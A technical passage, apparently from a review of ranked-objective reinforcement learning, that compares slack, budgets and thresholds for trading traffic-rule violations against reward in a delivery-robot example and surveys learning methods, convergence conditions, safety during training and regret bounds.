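For the delivery routes, $d^*$ is 0.010, so a slack of 0.002 gives a budget of 0.012. The best single route changes from Long to Middle, and the reward rises from 4 to 9. If the robot may mix routes, it also takes Short in one delivery out of 39, which raises its cost to exactly 0.012 and its reward to 9.03.

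A slack, a threshold and a budget that give the same results on today's streets can give different results once the streets change. The table compares a budget of 0.012, a threshold of 0.012 and a slack of 0.002 when every route's violation probability falls by 0.006, as it might after the city improves its signals, or rises by 0.010, as it might during roadworks. Each cell gives violations per 1,000 deliveries and expected reward.

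| Streets | Lowest attainable cost | Budget 0.012 | Threshold 0.012 | Slack 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.010 | 12; 9.03 | 12; 9.03 | 12; 9.03 |
| Better signals | 0.004 | 12; 9.18 | 12; 9.18 | 6; 9.03 |
| Roadworks | 0.020 | no policy | 20; 4 | 22; 9.03 |

When signals improve, slack makes the streets safer for other road users, whereas the budget and the threshold let the robot commit more avoidable violations to gain reward. Slack protects them less during the roadworks, because the robot still commits its two avoidable violations per 1,000 even though the streets are twice as dangerous. Under the threshold, it gives up all avoidable violations once the unavoidable ones exceed 12 per 1,000. An operator who thinks the public should bear at most 12 violations per 1,000 would prefer the threshold, and one who accepts two avoidable violations per 1,000 for faster delivery would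 prefer slack.

It is easy to read "slack is equivalent to a budget" as a claim that the two are interchangeable, but the known conversion runs from slack to budgets. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, convert one slack problem into a series of constrained MDPs. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, set out the steps:

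1. Minimize the top-ranked cost without any constraint, and record the lowest value.
2. Add the slack to that value and use the sum as a budget while optimizing the next objective.
3. Record the value this reaches, add the second slack, and keep both budgets while optimizing the third objective, and so on down the list.

A designer cannot set all the budgets in advance, because each depends on the solution to the previous problem. Converting a constrained MDP into a slack problem is possible only in part. If the budget $d$ is attainable, the equivalent slack is $\delta=d-d^*$, but the designer must first find the lowest attainable cost, $d^*$, and the resulting slack is valid only for that environment. If no policy can meet the budget, the slack would have to be negative. Wray and colleagues describe constrained MDPs as potentially more general than their own model.

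### Coin tosses and neglected crossings

A problem with slack ends in a constrained problem, so slack brings back the drawbacks of budgets. A robot with strictly ranked objectives never has to randomize, but Miura and colleagues show that a robot with slack may need to. In their example, two paths lead to a goal. The first path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the second path costs 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, the best policy takes the second path 30% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.7 on the second objective. A deterministic policy has to take the first path every time, at a cost of 1 on the second objective.

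Ruling out coin tosses also makes the best policy NP-hard to find, as Pineda and colleagues prove from the corresponding result for constrained MDPs.

Slack also brings back the problem of the neglected crossing. In the roadworks example, where one delivery in ten passes a crossing with a long red light, the lowest attainable cost is 0. A slack of 0.1 for the whole policy therefore lets the robot cross on red there every time, just as a budget of 0.1 did. Miura and colleagues measure slack only from the starting state, so their definition does not protect places that few runs reach.

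Like a strict ranking but unlike a cost budget, slack can't be set so tight that no policy meets it. Miura and colleagues prove that a best policy exists that is sure to reach the goal, provided that some policy is sure to reach it and that every policy that might never reach it has an infinite cost on the top-ranked objective. The second condition holds when the top objective is travel time but fails when it is a count of violations, because a robot that waits at the depot forever never breaks a rule and so has a cost of 0. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a robot that ranks safety first and is free to stay where it is.

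### Small allowances at every step

The simplest way to loosen the state-by-state deletion that produces a strictly ranked policy is to delete fewer actions. Let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards. With a tolerance $\tau$ on single actions, the agent keeps

$$A_1(s)=\Big\{a : Q_C(s,a)\le \min_{a'}Q_C(s,a')+\tau\Big\}$$

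and chooses among them by reward. This is convenient because the agent can decide in each state without tracking how much of the tolerance it has already used. The same convenience lets the allowances add up.

Suppose a delivery along Long passes ten junctions. At each one the robot can cut a corner, which saves time and adds 0.001 to the expected cost. With $\tau=0.001$ applied to each decision, cutting the corner is acceptable at every junction, so the robot cuts all ten and doubles its expected cost from 0.010 to 0.020. A slack of 0.002 for the whole policy would have let it cut only two.

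Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on this accumulation. In the long run, the discounted value of the top objective falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}=\tau\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots).$$

Each term of the series is the most the agent can give up at one step, $\tau$, discounted more at later steps. With $\tau=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 0.1, which is ten times the lowest attainable cost on the delivery routes and a hundred times $\tau$. The agent would come near this limit only if it gave up the full $\tau$ at almost every step of a very long run. Over ten junctions in a row, the sum is only about 0.0096.

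The bound is less useful for a traffic rule than it seems, because the probability of breaking the rule is an undiscounted cost and the bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without discounting, the extra cost can be as large as $\tau$ times the expected number of decisions, so it could reach 0.5 over a delivery with 500 decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove their bound only for the two highest-ranked objectives, so it covers one safety rule above the task reward but not a longer list of objectives.

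Skalse and colleagues include $\tau$ because a learning agent's estimates almost never tie exactly, so without some tolerance it would never get to the second objective. They don't intend it as a way to trade safety for reward. Their theorem that the agent learns the strict ranking requires $\tau$ to be smaller than the difference between the values of any two actions in any state. Taken literally, this condition rules out every positive $\tau$ when two actions tie, since their difference is zero, and reward matters only when actions tie. The condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference. For a choice among Long, Canal and Middle, $\tau$ would then have to stay below 0.001. Skalse and colleagues concede that a designer generally can't determine this limit in advance.

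Thresholds on single actions let cost accumulate in a different way. Suppose the robot applies a threshold of 0.012 to its expected future cost at every decision, assuming it will act safely afterwards. The first half of a trip has a cost of 0.008 and the safest second half has 0.003, so the robot sets out with an expected total of 0.011. Halfway there, it checks again, and a faster second half with a cost of 0.012 passes because the check doesn't count the 0.008 already incurred. The whole trip has a cost of 0.020. Tercan and Prabhu report earlier work that found this problem in a threshold-based learning method, which could not take account of rewards the agent had already received.

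### Dividing the slack among the states

Wray and colleagues avoid the accumulation by working backwards from the total. If the designer wants to lose at most $\delta$ on an objective, each action may lose at most

$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

Even if the agent gives up $\eta$ at every step forever, its discounted losses total $\eta/(1-\gamma)=\delta$. This bound holds from every state, not only the start state.

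It is also very strict. With $\delta=0.002$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the allowance per action is 0.00002. Assuming the route costs are already discounted, the single decision to take Middle instead of Long adds 0.001 to the cost, fifty times the allowance. The robot therefore stays on Long, although switching would use only half the total slack. To make Middle acceptable under this rule, the designer would have to raise $\delta$ to 0.1, and the guarantee would then permit 100 extra violations per 1,000 deliveries, the same figure as in the bound of Skalse and colleagues.

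Pineda and colleagues' central criticism, as Miura and colleagues report it, is that limiting the slack state by state restricts the available actions too much, so the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one within the same total slack. If Middle earned nine million in the delivery example, a slack of 0.002 on the whole policy would still send the robot along Middle, but the state-by-state rule would still send it along Long for a reward of 4. Tercan and Prabhu add that slacks small enough to keep the guarantee are generally too tight to express what a user wants. By their account, Pineda and colleagues found that an algorithm with looser slacks loses its guarantee but can still be useful in practice. Wray and colleagues also accept that a designer may relax the bound.

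For a traffic rule, however, some of this strictness is useful. At the crossing with the long red light, going on red adds 1 to the expected future cost. A slack of 0.1 for the whole policy permits this because few deliveries pass that way. The rule of Wray and colleagues forbids it because, with $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, no action may add more than 0.001 in any state. Pineda and colleagues judge a policy by its total from the start. By that standard, the stricter rule gives up reward unnecessarily, but a bus driver approaching the crossing on green would judge the policy by what the robot does there.

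### A choice that depends on the other options

Slack has a further effect that neither a strict ranking nor a fixed threshold has. Suppose the robot has to commit to either Middle, with a cost of 0.011 and a reward of 9, or a new route, Harbour, with a cost of 0.0125 and a reward of 9.5. The lowest attainable cost is 0.011, so a slack of 0.002 allows costs up to 0.013. The robot takes Harbour because it is within that limit and earns more.

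Now the city opens Long. The lowest attainable cost drops to 0.010, so the limit drops to 0.012 and Harbour no longer qualifies. The robot switches from Harbour to Middle, even though it never uses Long and nothing about Middle or Harbour has changed. If the robot may mix routes, the change is smaller, from taking Harbour on every delivery to taking it on two out of three.

A fixed threshold of 0.012 would select Middle in both cases. A strict ranking would select Middle before Long opened and Long afterwards, so the robot could switch to a new route, but adding that route could not change its preference between the two old ones.

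The same numbers show that slack doesn't define an order at all. If the robot compares the routes two at a time with a slack of 0.002, it gets these results:

| Pair | Difference in cost | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Middle | 0.001 | reward | Middle |
| Middle and Harbour | 0.0015 | reward | Harbour |
| Harbour and Long | 0.0025 | safety | Long |

Middle beats Long, Harbour beats Middle, and Long beats Harbour. This breaks Transitivity, one of the three axioms that a strict ranking satisfies. Each step up in risk is small enough to ignore, but two steps together are not, as in Huemer's paired actions. A threshold avoids this cycle because it compares each route with the same fixed level.

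Because the standard depends on which options are listed, an operator can loosen it without changing the slack. If the operator leaves Long off the robot's map, the robot can take Harbour and still be within 0.002 of the safest available route. The list can also make the standard too tight to be useful. If staying at the depot counts as an option, the lowest attainable cost is 0, so a slack of 0.002 becomes a budget of 0.002. The robot then takes Middle in two deliveries out of eleven and stays at the depot for the rest.

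### Slack on the task instead of the rule

Some designers rank the task first and allow slack on it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein do this to reduce negative side effects, which are harms that the agent's model of the world leaves out and designers find hard to foresee. Their agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback while it works, and it may fall a little short of its best task performance to cause fewer of them.

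On the delivery routes, this order can lead to the same behaviour as safety first with slack. The best attainable reward is 10. With a slack of 1, the robot has to earn at least 9 on average, and the safest way to do that is to take Middle every time. But if the reward for Short rose to 100, the robot would have to average at least 99, and it would take Short in 90 deliveries out of 91, with nearly 50 violations per 1,000. A slack on the reward limits how much reward the robot may give up for safety, not how many violations occur. That may be reasonable for scuffed floors or other mild harms that nobody could list beforehand, but a red-light rule needs the slack on the cost.

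### Setting a tolerance that others can check

The designer should state the tolerance as an undiscounted probability of violation. With $\gamma=0.99$, a slack of 0.002 in discounted cost could permit more than 5 avoidable violations per 1,000 deliveries if they all happened at step 100. A city council can discuss a figure such as "at most 2 avoidable violations per 1,000 deliveries".

The tolerance should also apply to the whole policy, since allowances for single actions either add up or become too small to use. The designer can add a secondary cap on single actions to protect rarely visited places. Suppose the robot first deletes every action that adds more than 0.002 to its lowest attainable future cost, and then maximizes reward with a total slack of 0.002. The first step deletes crossing on red at the diverted crossing, which adds 1, and Short, which adds 0.040. Middle adds only 0.001,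 so it remains available and the robot takes it every time. The total slack keeps the small costs that the cap allows from adding up to more than 0.002.

How large the tolerance should be depends on why the designer wants one. A designer may think one avoidable violation per 1,000 deliveries is acceptable in exchange for much faster service. That is a value judgment, and new data gives no reason to change it. Or the designer may want strict precedence and need the tolerance only because the estimates are noisy, in which case it should shrink as the data improves. In one of Skalse and colleagues' training methods, the tolerance similarly decays towards zero.

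Suppose cost estimates are noisy, but each is within $e$ of the true cost. Two equally safe policies can then differ by up to $2e$ in their estimates, so $2e$ is the smallest slack that is sure to keep both. This slack can also let in less safe policies, because a policy whose estimate is within $2e$ of the lowest estimate can have a true cost up to $4e$ above the true minimum.

With 10,000 test deliveries on each route, the standard error of a violation rate near 0.010 is about 0.001. Taking $e$ as two standard errors gives a slack of 0.004, and the chosen route's true violation rate may be up to 0.008 above the lowest. The robot can't reliably tell Long, Canal, Middle and Harbour apart on safety, and it will usually take Harbour. With a million deliveries on each route, the slack falls to 0.0004 and the largest true excess to 0.0008, which is less than the 0.001 difference between Middle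 and Long. The robot then excludes Middle and Harbour, treats Canal and Long as tied, which a strict ranking on raw estimates failed to do, and picks Canal for its higher reward.

To check a slack, an auditor needs the lowest attainable cost as well as the violation count. The operator can supply it by publishing the list of options, the estimated minimum and the resulting limit, here 0.012. The auditor can then treat the limit like any budget. A true rate of 0.012 is two standard errors above 0.010 after about 12,000 deliveries. The city could also fix the limit as a threshold for a year, then recalculate it. During that year, dropping a safe route from the map would not raise the limit, and if the streets became too dangerous for the robots to meet it, they would commit as few violations as possible.

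The council also has to choose the period over which it counts violations. With a slack of 0.002 per delivery, a thousand robots making 20 deliveries a day each may commit 40 avoidable violations a day, or about 14,600 a year. An allowance for each delivery adds up over the city's millions of deliveries, just as an allowance for each junction does.

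## How agents learn ranked objectives

The proof that a ranked MDP has one best policy works by deleting, in each state, every action with an avoidable future cost. It assumes those costs are known. A learning agent has only estimates of them, and it has to decide which actions to delete while the estimates are still changing.

### One table for each objective

Q-learning is a standard method for small problems. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each pair of state and action. The number estimates the future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the agent moves the entry for the state it was in and the action it took part of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

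Skalse and colleagues give the agent one table per objective. The delivery robot has a table $Q_C$ of future cost and a table $Q_R$ of future reward. To choose an action, it finds the set $A_1(s)$ of actions whose estimated cost is within $\tau$ of the lowest, then takes the action in that set with the highest estimated reward. With more objectives, it filters the remaining actions again for each one.

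After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with cost $c$ and reward $r$, the robot updates both tables:

$$Q_C(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_C(s,a)+\alpha\Big(c+\gamma_C\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')\Big)$$

$$Q_R(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_R(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma_R\max_{a'\in A_1(s')}Q_R(s',a')\Big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each entry moves. The cost update is ordinary Q-learning. The reward update is the same, except that its maximum covers only the actions that pass the cost filter in the next state.

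Suppose the robot reaches a kerb where the pedestrian signal is green but about to change, and its tables hold these estimates:

| Action | Future cost $Q_C$ | Future reward $Q_R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 0.0400 | 9.5 |
| Wait for the next green | 0.0101 | 6 |
| Take the footbridge | 0.0100 | 4 |

With $\tau=0.0005$, the robot keeps every action with a cost of at most 0.0105. This rules out going now, and the robot waits because waiting has a higher reward than taking the footbridge. With $\tau=0$, the robot would take the footbridge because the footbridge's cost is 0.0001 lower, a difference that may be noise.

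Suppose also that the robot reached this kerb by driving along the pavement, a step with no cost or reward whose reward entry was 5. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma_R=0.9$, the step's new target is $0.9\times 6=5.4$, so the entry rises to 5.2. If the robot instead took the maximum over all three actions, the target would be $0.9\times 9.5=8.55$ and the entry would rise to 6.775. The entry would then include reward that the robot can earn only through an action its ranking forbids. As a result, the robot might drive to this kerb instead of taking an equally safe route that is really worth 6.

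### When the tables converge

Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the strictly ranked policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards and costs are bounded.
- Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy ends the run with probability one.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. (They must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.)
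- The tolerance $\tau$ is positive but smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions in any state, on every objective.

The proof takes the objectives in order of rank. The table for the top objective is learned by ordinary Q-learning and converges independently of the others. Once it has converged, the set of allowed actions stops changing, so learning the next table is ordinary Q-learning on a smaller MDP with only those actions.

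The third condition matters for traffic rules because the probability of a violation is an undiscounted cost. If a robot can wait at a kerb forever, it has a policy that never ends the run, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Taken literally, the condition on $\tau$ excludes ties, and reward can affect the agent's choice only when there are ties. The paper's supplement shows that this was unintended, because it discusses two actions with equal true values and warns that an agent may wrongly drop one if $\tau$ shrinks faster than their estimated values approach each other.

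So $\tau$ only has to be smaller than the smallest *nonzero* difference. Call that difference $g$, and suppose every estimate is within $e$ of the truth. Tied actions can then differ by up to $2e$ in the tables, and actions that are not tied differ by at least $g-2e$. The filter sorts them correctly if

$$2e\le\tau<g-2e.$$

As the agent learns, $e$ falls towards zero, so any $\tau$ between 0 and $g$ eventually works. At the kerb, suppose waiting and the footbridge both have a true cost of 0.010 and going now has a true cost of 0.040. A tolerance of 0.0005 then works once the errors are at most 0.00025.

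A designer who doesn't know $g$ could let the tolerance fall to zero during training. Skalse and colleagues expect this to work if the tolerance falls slowly enough, but they don't prove it. In their experiments, they set the tolerance to a fixed fraction of the best value, between 0.1% and 5%. This suits a designer who doesn't know the scale of the rewards, but it works poorly for a rare cost. After the last crossing, the lowest future cost is zero, so the tolerance is zero too. If a neural network estimates the costs, the choice of action will then depend on its small errors instead of on the reward.

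Adding objectives doesn't slow learning much. On randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, the number of episodes until learning settled grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

### Continuous actions and a veto

A robot that sets its speed and steering as continuous numbers can't list its actions and filter them one by one. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, build the filter into the score instead. They use soft Q-learning, in which the agent picks actions at random with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. For one safety rule above the task, the combined score is

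$$Q_{\succ}(s,a)=\ln c(s,a)+Q_R(s,a),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the action is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the safest one and 0 if it isn't. Since $\ln 1=0$, the filter leaves the score of a permitted action unchanged. The logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so a forbidden action has probability zero.

At the kerb, an agent that used reward alone would go now about 97% of the time. With the filter and $\varepsilon=0.0005$, it never goes. It waits about 88% of the time and otherwise takes the footbridge. The filter acts as a veto, which Balogh found to be the only sufficient penalty when the agent's own values have no bound.

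Rietz and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that ranked problems in reinforcement learning can be turned into a single reward. That doesn't conflict with the axioms, because their reward takes the value minus infinity, which no ordinary utility does. A designer can't write the reward down in advance, because it depends on $c$, which the agent can compute only after it has learned the safety values.

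To find permitted actions, the agent samples actions from the policy it learned for the safety rule, discards those outside the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and weights the rest by $e^{Q_R}$. Rietz and colleagues prove convergence for finite sets of permitted actions but acknowledge that the exact procedure is intractable in large or continuous spaces, where neural networks have to approximate it. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ for every objective except the last. Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting the learned values in a few key states and choosing a tolerance that excludes the unwanted actions.

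Keeping the tables separate lets the designer combine skills that agents learned independently. In one simulation, an agent had to reach the top of a map while avoiding an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. When the researchers combined an avoidance skill and a navigation skill without further training, the agent never collided but sometimes got stuck inside the U, because the navigation values were calculated as if it could drive straight through. After the researchers retrained only those values on data recorded earlier, the agent drove out and around the obstacle.

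### Why thresholded Q-learning fails

An older family of methods clips the values in each table at a threshold. Accounts of its origin differ. Skalse and colleagues call the algorithm of Gábor and colleagues a special case of their own with $\tau=0$, which has no thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu say the same algorithm clips, and Wray and colleagues likewise associate it with a minimum value for each criterion. The 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues supports the second account, because in its example of a hungry ass, food beyond a fixed amount stops counting. The description by Skalse and colleagues fits only if the designer sets no thresholds.

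In the clipped version, the table for the top objective follows

$$\hat Q_1(s,a)=\min\Big(h,\;\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_1(s',a')\big]\Big),$$

and an action is acceptable if its entry reaches the threshold $h$. Tercan and Prabhu show with a small maze that this can't express a common kind of task. The agent starts at the edge of a grid, and the goal is two cells away in a straight line. A tile with a penalty lies in between, and the way round it takes four moves. Reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding penalty tiles second, so the agent should go round. The first objective pays 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

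With $\gamma=0.9$ and $h=0.7$, the move into the goal has a clipped value of 0.7. The best move one cell earlier has a value of $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, which is below the threshold, and earlier moves have even lower values. The same happens for any positive threshold up to 1. The agent therefore treats the first objective as unmet everywhere except next to the goal, so it keeps maximizing that objective, takes the shortest path and crosses the penalty tile.

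Without discounting, the agent makes the opposite mistake. Every action has a clipped value of 0.7 because the agent could still reach the goal later. All actions are therefore acceptable, so the agent can avoid the penalty by never going to the goal.

Tercan and Prabhu say that a slack leads to a similar contradiction, and the maze's layout shows how. At the start, the straight move is worth 0.9 and the first move of the detour is worth $0.9^3=0.729$, so the slack must be at least 0.171 to permit the detour. But an agent that drives into the outer wall stays where it is, and that move is worth 0.81, only 0.09 below the best. So any slack that permits the detour also permits driving into the wall forever, which avoids the penalty just as well.

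Q-learning assumes that the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there or what it has already earned. A threshold breaks this assumption, because whether the agent meets the threshold depends on the whole run. Earlier tests didn't reveal the problem. In one, the lower-ranked objective was to finish quickly, so the agent headed for the goal anyway.

Strictly ranked Q-learning avoids these contradictions but doesn't solve the maze. With discounting, the agent crosses the penalty tile because reaching the goal sooner scores higher on the top objective. Without discounting, the maze violates the condition that every policy ends the run. Similarly, a robot that ranks delivery above traffic rules would run red lights to arrive sooner with discounting, and might never arrive without it.

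### Holding higher objectives in place

Other methods adjust the policy directly, so they don't need a table to judge each action. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters $\theta$ determine the probability of each action in each state. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ improves that objective fastest. Policy-gradient methods estimate this direction from experience and take many small steps along it.

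Skalse and colleagues also have a method of this type, which combines policy gradients with the Lagrangian method. For the delivery robot, the first problem is to minimize cost with no limit. Let $k$ be the cost that the policy reaches. The next problem is

$$\max_\theta\;J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le k+\tau,$$

and a multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit as it would enforce a budget. With a third objective, the reward reached here would become another limit. The method therefore solves a chain of constrained MDPs, but the agent finds the limits by learning and the designer doesn't set them in advance. On the three routes, a robot that learns well finds $k=0.010$. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero during training, it ends up on Long.

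Solving the problems one after another can waste experience, so Skalse and colleagues solve them together at different speeds. The policy responds quickly to cost, with step size $\beta_1$, and slowly to reward, with step size $\beta_2$. The variable $k$ tracks the cost while it changes and stays fixed once it settles. The reward updates are slow enough that the cost can be treated as settled at each one.

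All this amounts to a single update with a changing penalty weight. The gradient for lower cost has the weight $\beta_1+\lambda\beta_2$ and the gradient for reward has the weight $\beta_2$, so cost counts

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}+\lambda$$

times as much as reward. The method requires $\beta_2/\beta_1$ to fall to zero, so this weight grows without limit. With $\beta_1=t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_2=t^{-0.9}$ at update $t$, the ratio is only about 63 after a million updates and passes 5,000, the weight at which Long beats Middle, after about two trillion. The multiplier has to supply the rest.

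Skalse and colleagues prove that the ranked method keeps the guarantees of the single-objective method it builds on. With A2C, a basic policy-gradient method that also learns a value estimate, it is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, meaning that no nearby policy does better on the ranked objectives. With PPO, which penalizes large changes to the policy, it comes close to a global optimum if the policy and value networks have two layers and meet some technical conditions. The remaining error goes to zero as the networks grow infinitely wide.

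A local optimum on cost weakens the ranking. If the cost settles at 0.012 when a lower value was achievable, the method treats 0.012 as the limit, and the robot may accept the extra cost to earn more reward, as it would under a budget of 0.012.

### Projecting the gradients

Tercan and Prabhu protect the higher objectives by changing the direction of each step. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient for safety is $(1,0)$ and the gradient for reward is $(-1,1)$. A step along the reward gradient would make the policy less safe. The nearest direction that doesn't reduce safety is $(0,1)$, perpendicular to the safety gradient.

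A step perpendicular to the safety gradient can still lower safety slightly, because a gradient describes only infinitely small changes. Take a safety score of $-x^2-y^2$ at the point $(1,0)$. The step $(0,0.1)$ is perpendicular to the gradient, but it lowers the score from $-1$ to $-1.01$. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require each direction to stay inside a cone around the safety gradient, at an angle of at most $90^\circ-\Delta$. With $\Delta=10^\circ$, the direction in the example becomes about $(-0.14,0.80)$, and a small step in that direction slightly improves safety while raising reward.

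At every update, their algorithm finds the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold. It projects that objective's gradient onto the cones of all higher-ranked objectives. If no direction lies in every cone, the algorithm stops. An optional rule ignores objectives that are well above their thresholds, so the agent can give up some of the surplus.

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, no update lowers a higher-ranked objective, and the current objective rises until no sufficiently cautious improvement remains. They assume every objective is a smooth, concave function of the parameters. The expected return of a neural-network policy is generally not concave, so the proof doesn't cover their own experiments.

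Those experiments used two mazes, with ten differently seeded training runs on each. When avoiding penalty tiles ranked first and speed second, 7 of the 10 runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. When reaching the goal ranked first and avoiding the tiles second, the order on which thresholded Q-learning fails, 4 of 10 did. The method can solve both tasks, but a single training run has a fair chance of producing a policy that fails. Ten runs are too few to show that one task is harder, since the 95% intervals are about 35% to 93% for the first result and 12% to 74% for the second.

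In a third test, an agent had to search a binary tree for a leaf with the right mix of six nutrients. Both thresholded Q-learning and projection with $\Delta=0$, which permits perpendicular steps, failed. Tercan and Prabhu trained their agents with REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, and suspect that the projection is sensitive to noise in the gradients.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, remove the thresholds, which they consider hard to set without prior knowledge. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for objective $i$ and $g_M$ the gradient for the lowest-ranked one. Each update follows the solution $d$ of

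$$\min_d\;\lVert d-g_M\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}d\ge-\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every objective } i,$$

with every tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ set to zero by default. They solve this with Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto one constraint at a time and keeps track of its earlier corrections. For a task with one goal, it took 0.9 milliseconds, against 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers. With 100 goals, the advantage had disappeared.

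Often every direction harms at least one objective, so training stalls. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by drawing a number $N$ at random before each update and using only the top $N$ objectives. If these still permit no movement, they reduce $N$ by one and try again. Without this step, an agent with two goals ended up with a higher return on the lower-ranked one. Early in training it had seen few states, so its gradient estimates were biased and made forbidden directions look permitted.

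Qiu and colleagues claim convergence to a local or global optimum of the ranking, provided the objectives are smooth, the value estimates learn faster than the policy, and the step size is at most

$$\min_i\frac{2\,g_i^{\top}d}{L_i\lVert d\rVert^2},$$

where $L_i$ limits how quickly the gradient of objective $i$ can change. This bound fails where the ranking matters most. If the reward gradient conflicts with safety, the projection is perpendicular to at least one higher-ranked gradient. For that objective $g_i^{\top}d=0$, so the largest permitted step is zero. In the two-parameter example, the direction $(0,1)$ has exactly this defect, which is the one that the cones were meant to repair.

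Qiu and colleagues compared their method with others on a simulated map with an obstacle, using 10 runs per method, and report that theirs completed every subtask. In the task with one goal, the cone method of Tercan and Prabhu and the PPO version of Skalse and colleagues' method reached the goal region with higher returns but didn't avoid the obstacle, even though avoiding it had higher priority. Qiu and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, and they attribute the failures partly to thresholds and multiplier settings that are hard to choose.

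### Safety while the agent is still learning

Skalse and colleagues promise a safe policy at the end of training, but explicitly not during it. Their theorem for the tabular case even requires unsafe behaviour, because the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Suppose the robot at a red light has three possible moves, one of which crosses the road, and it picks a move at random 5% of the time, the rate in their experiments. It then crosses on red about 1.7% of the time, even after it has learned not to.

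The theorem requires the share of random moves to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of random moves is infinite. If the robot moves at random with probability $1/n$ on its $n$th visit to the light, it makes about five random crossings in the first million visits and never stops making them entirely.

Under Tercan and Prabhu's assumptions, an objective that has reached its threshold stays there while the agent learns the other objectives. Until it reaches the threshold, nothing limits the violations.

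Qiu and colleagues write that their method guarantees strict priority during training. Their second theorem sets a lower limit on the change in each objective in one update, but the formula subtracts an error term, so the limit can be negative. The theorem therefore limits how much safety an update can lose but doesn't rule out a loss.

Rietz and colleagues' agent first learns the safety rule without any restriction. The filter then keeps it from choosing forbidden actions while it learns the task. In their navigation test, it was the only agent that kept collisions at zero during this second stage. The five alternatives also started with a good avoidance skill or learned one alongside the task, but they drifted towards shorter routes through the obstacle. One of them was the same method with an ordinary negative reward in place of the filter.

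The safety guarantee holds only to the extent that the learned safety values are accurate. To learn that an obstacle is dangerous, the agent normally has to hit it during the first stage. A delivery company could confine that stage to a simulator, but any error in the simulator would then affect which actions the filter allows on the street.

### Bounds on the total shortfall

Convergence theorems don't limit how many violations an agent commits before it converges. Regret does. For the delivery robot, the regret on cost after $K$ deliveries is

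$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d^*\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy on delivery $k$ and $d^*$ the lowest attainable cost. This is the expected number of avoidable violations so far. No term can be negative, so a careful delivery can't cancel a careless one.

The first regret results for ranked objectives concern bandits, which are problems with a single state, like the choice among the three routes. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) proves that the total shortfall can stay bounded if the learner has certain prior information about the options. Without that information, the shortfall grows at most like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. On the routes, ignoring those factors and constants, this works out to an average of 0.01 avoidable violations per delivery after a million deliveries and 0.001, the difference between Long and Middle, after a billion.

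Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, extend such bounds to problems with many states and call theirs the first algorithm for multi-objective reinforcement learning with a regret guarantee. They assume a linear MDP, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ features. For episodes of $H$ steps, the regret on objective $i$ grows at most like

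$$\big(1+\kappa+\dots+\kappa^{i-1}\big)\sqrt{d^2H^4K},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. The number $\kappa$ (they write $\lambda$, but it isn't a penalty weight) measures how strongly the objectives conflict.

The bracket is 1 for the top objective, so the bound on violations doesn't get worse when the designer adds objectives below the safety rule, as one would want from a ranking. Conflict between objectives loosens the bounds for the lower ones instead. If $\kappa$ measures the reward available per unit of extra cost, as its description suggests, it would be 5,000 for the delivery routes, and the bound for reward would be about 5,000 times looser than the bound for cost.

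The bound is far too loose to certify a real robot. With 10 features and 50 steps per delivery, and ignoring constants, the average number of avoidable violations per delivery is at most $25{,}000/\sqrt K$ after $K$ deliveries. After a million deliveries the bound is 25, although a delivery can have at most one violation. It falls below 0.001 after about $6\times10^{14}$ deliveries. This is the worst case, and the robot may learn much faster.

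Xue and colleagues also cover environments that are only approximately linear. An approximation error of $\epsilon$ adds a term proportional to $\epsilon dH^2K$, which grows in proportion to the number of deliveries. With the same features and steps, an error of one in a million raises the bound on avoidable violations per delivery by up to 0.025, more than twice the unavoidable rate on Long. Further training does not reduce this increase.

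## Ranked objectives written in temporal logic

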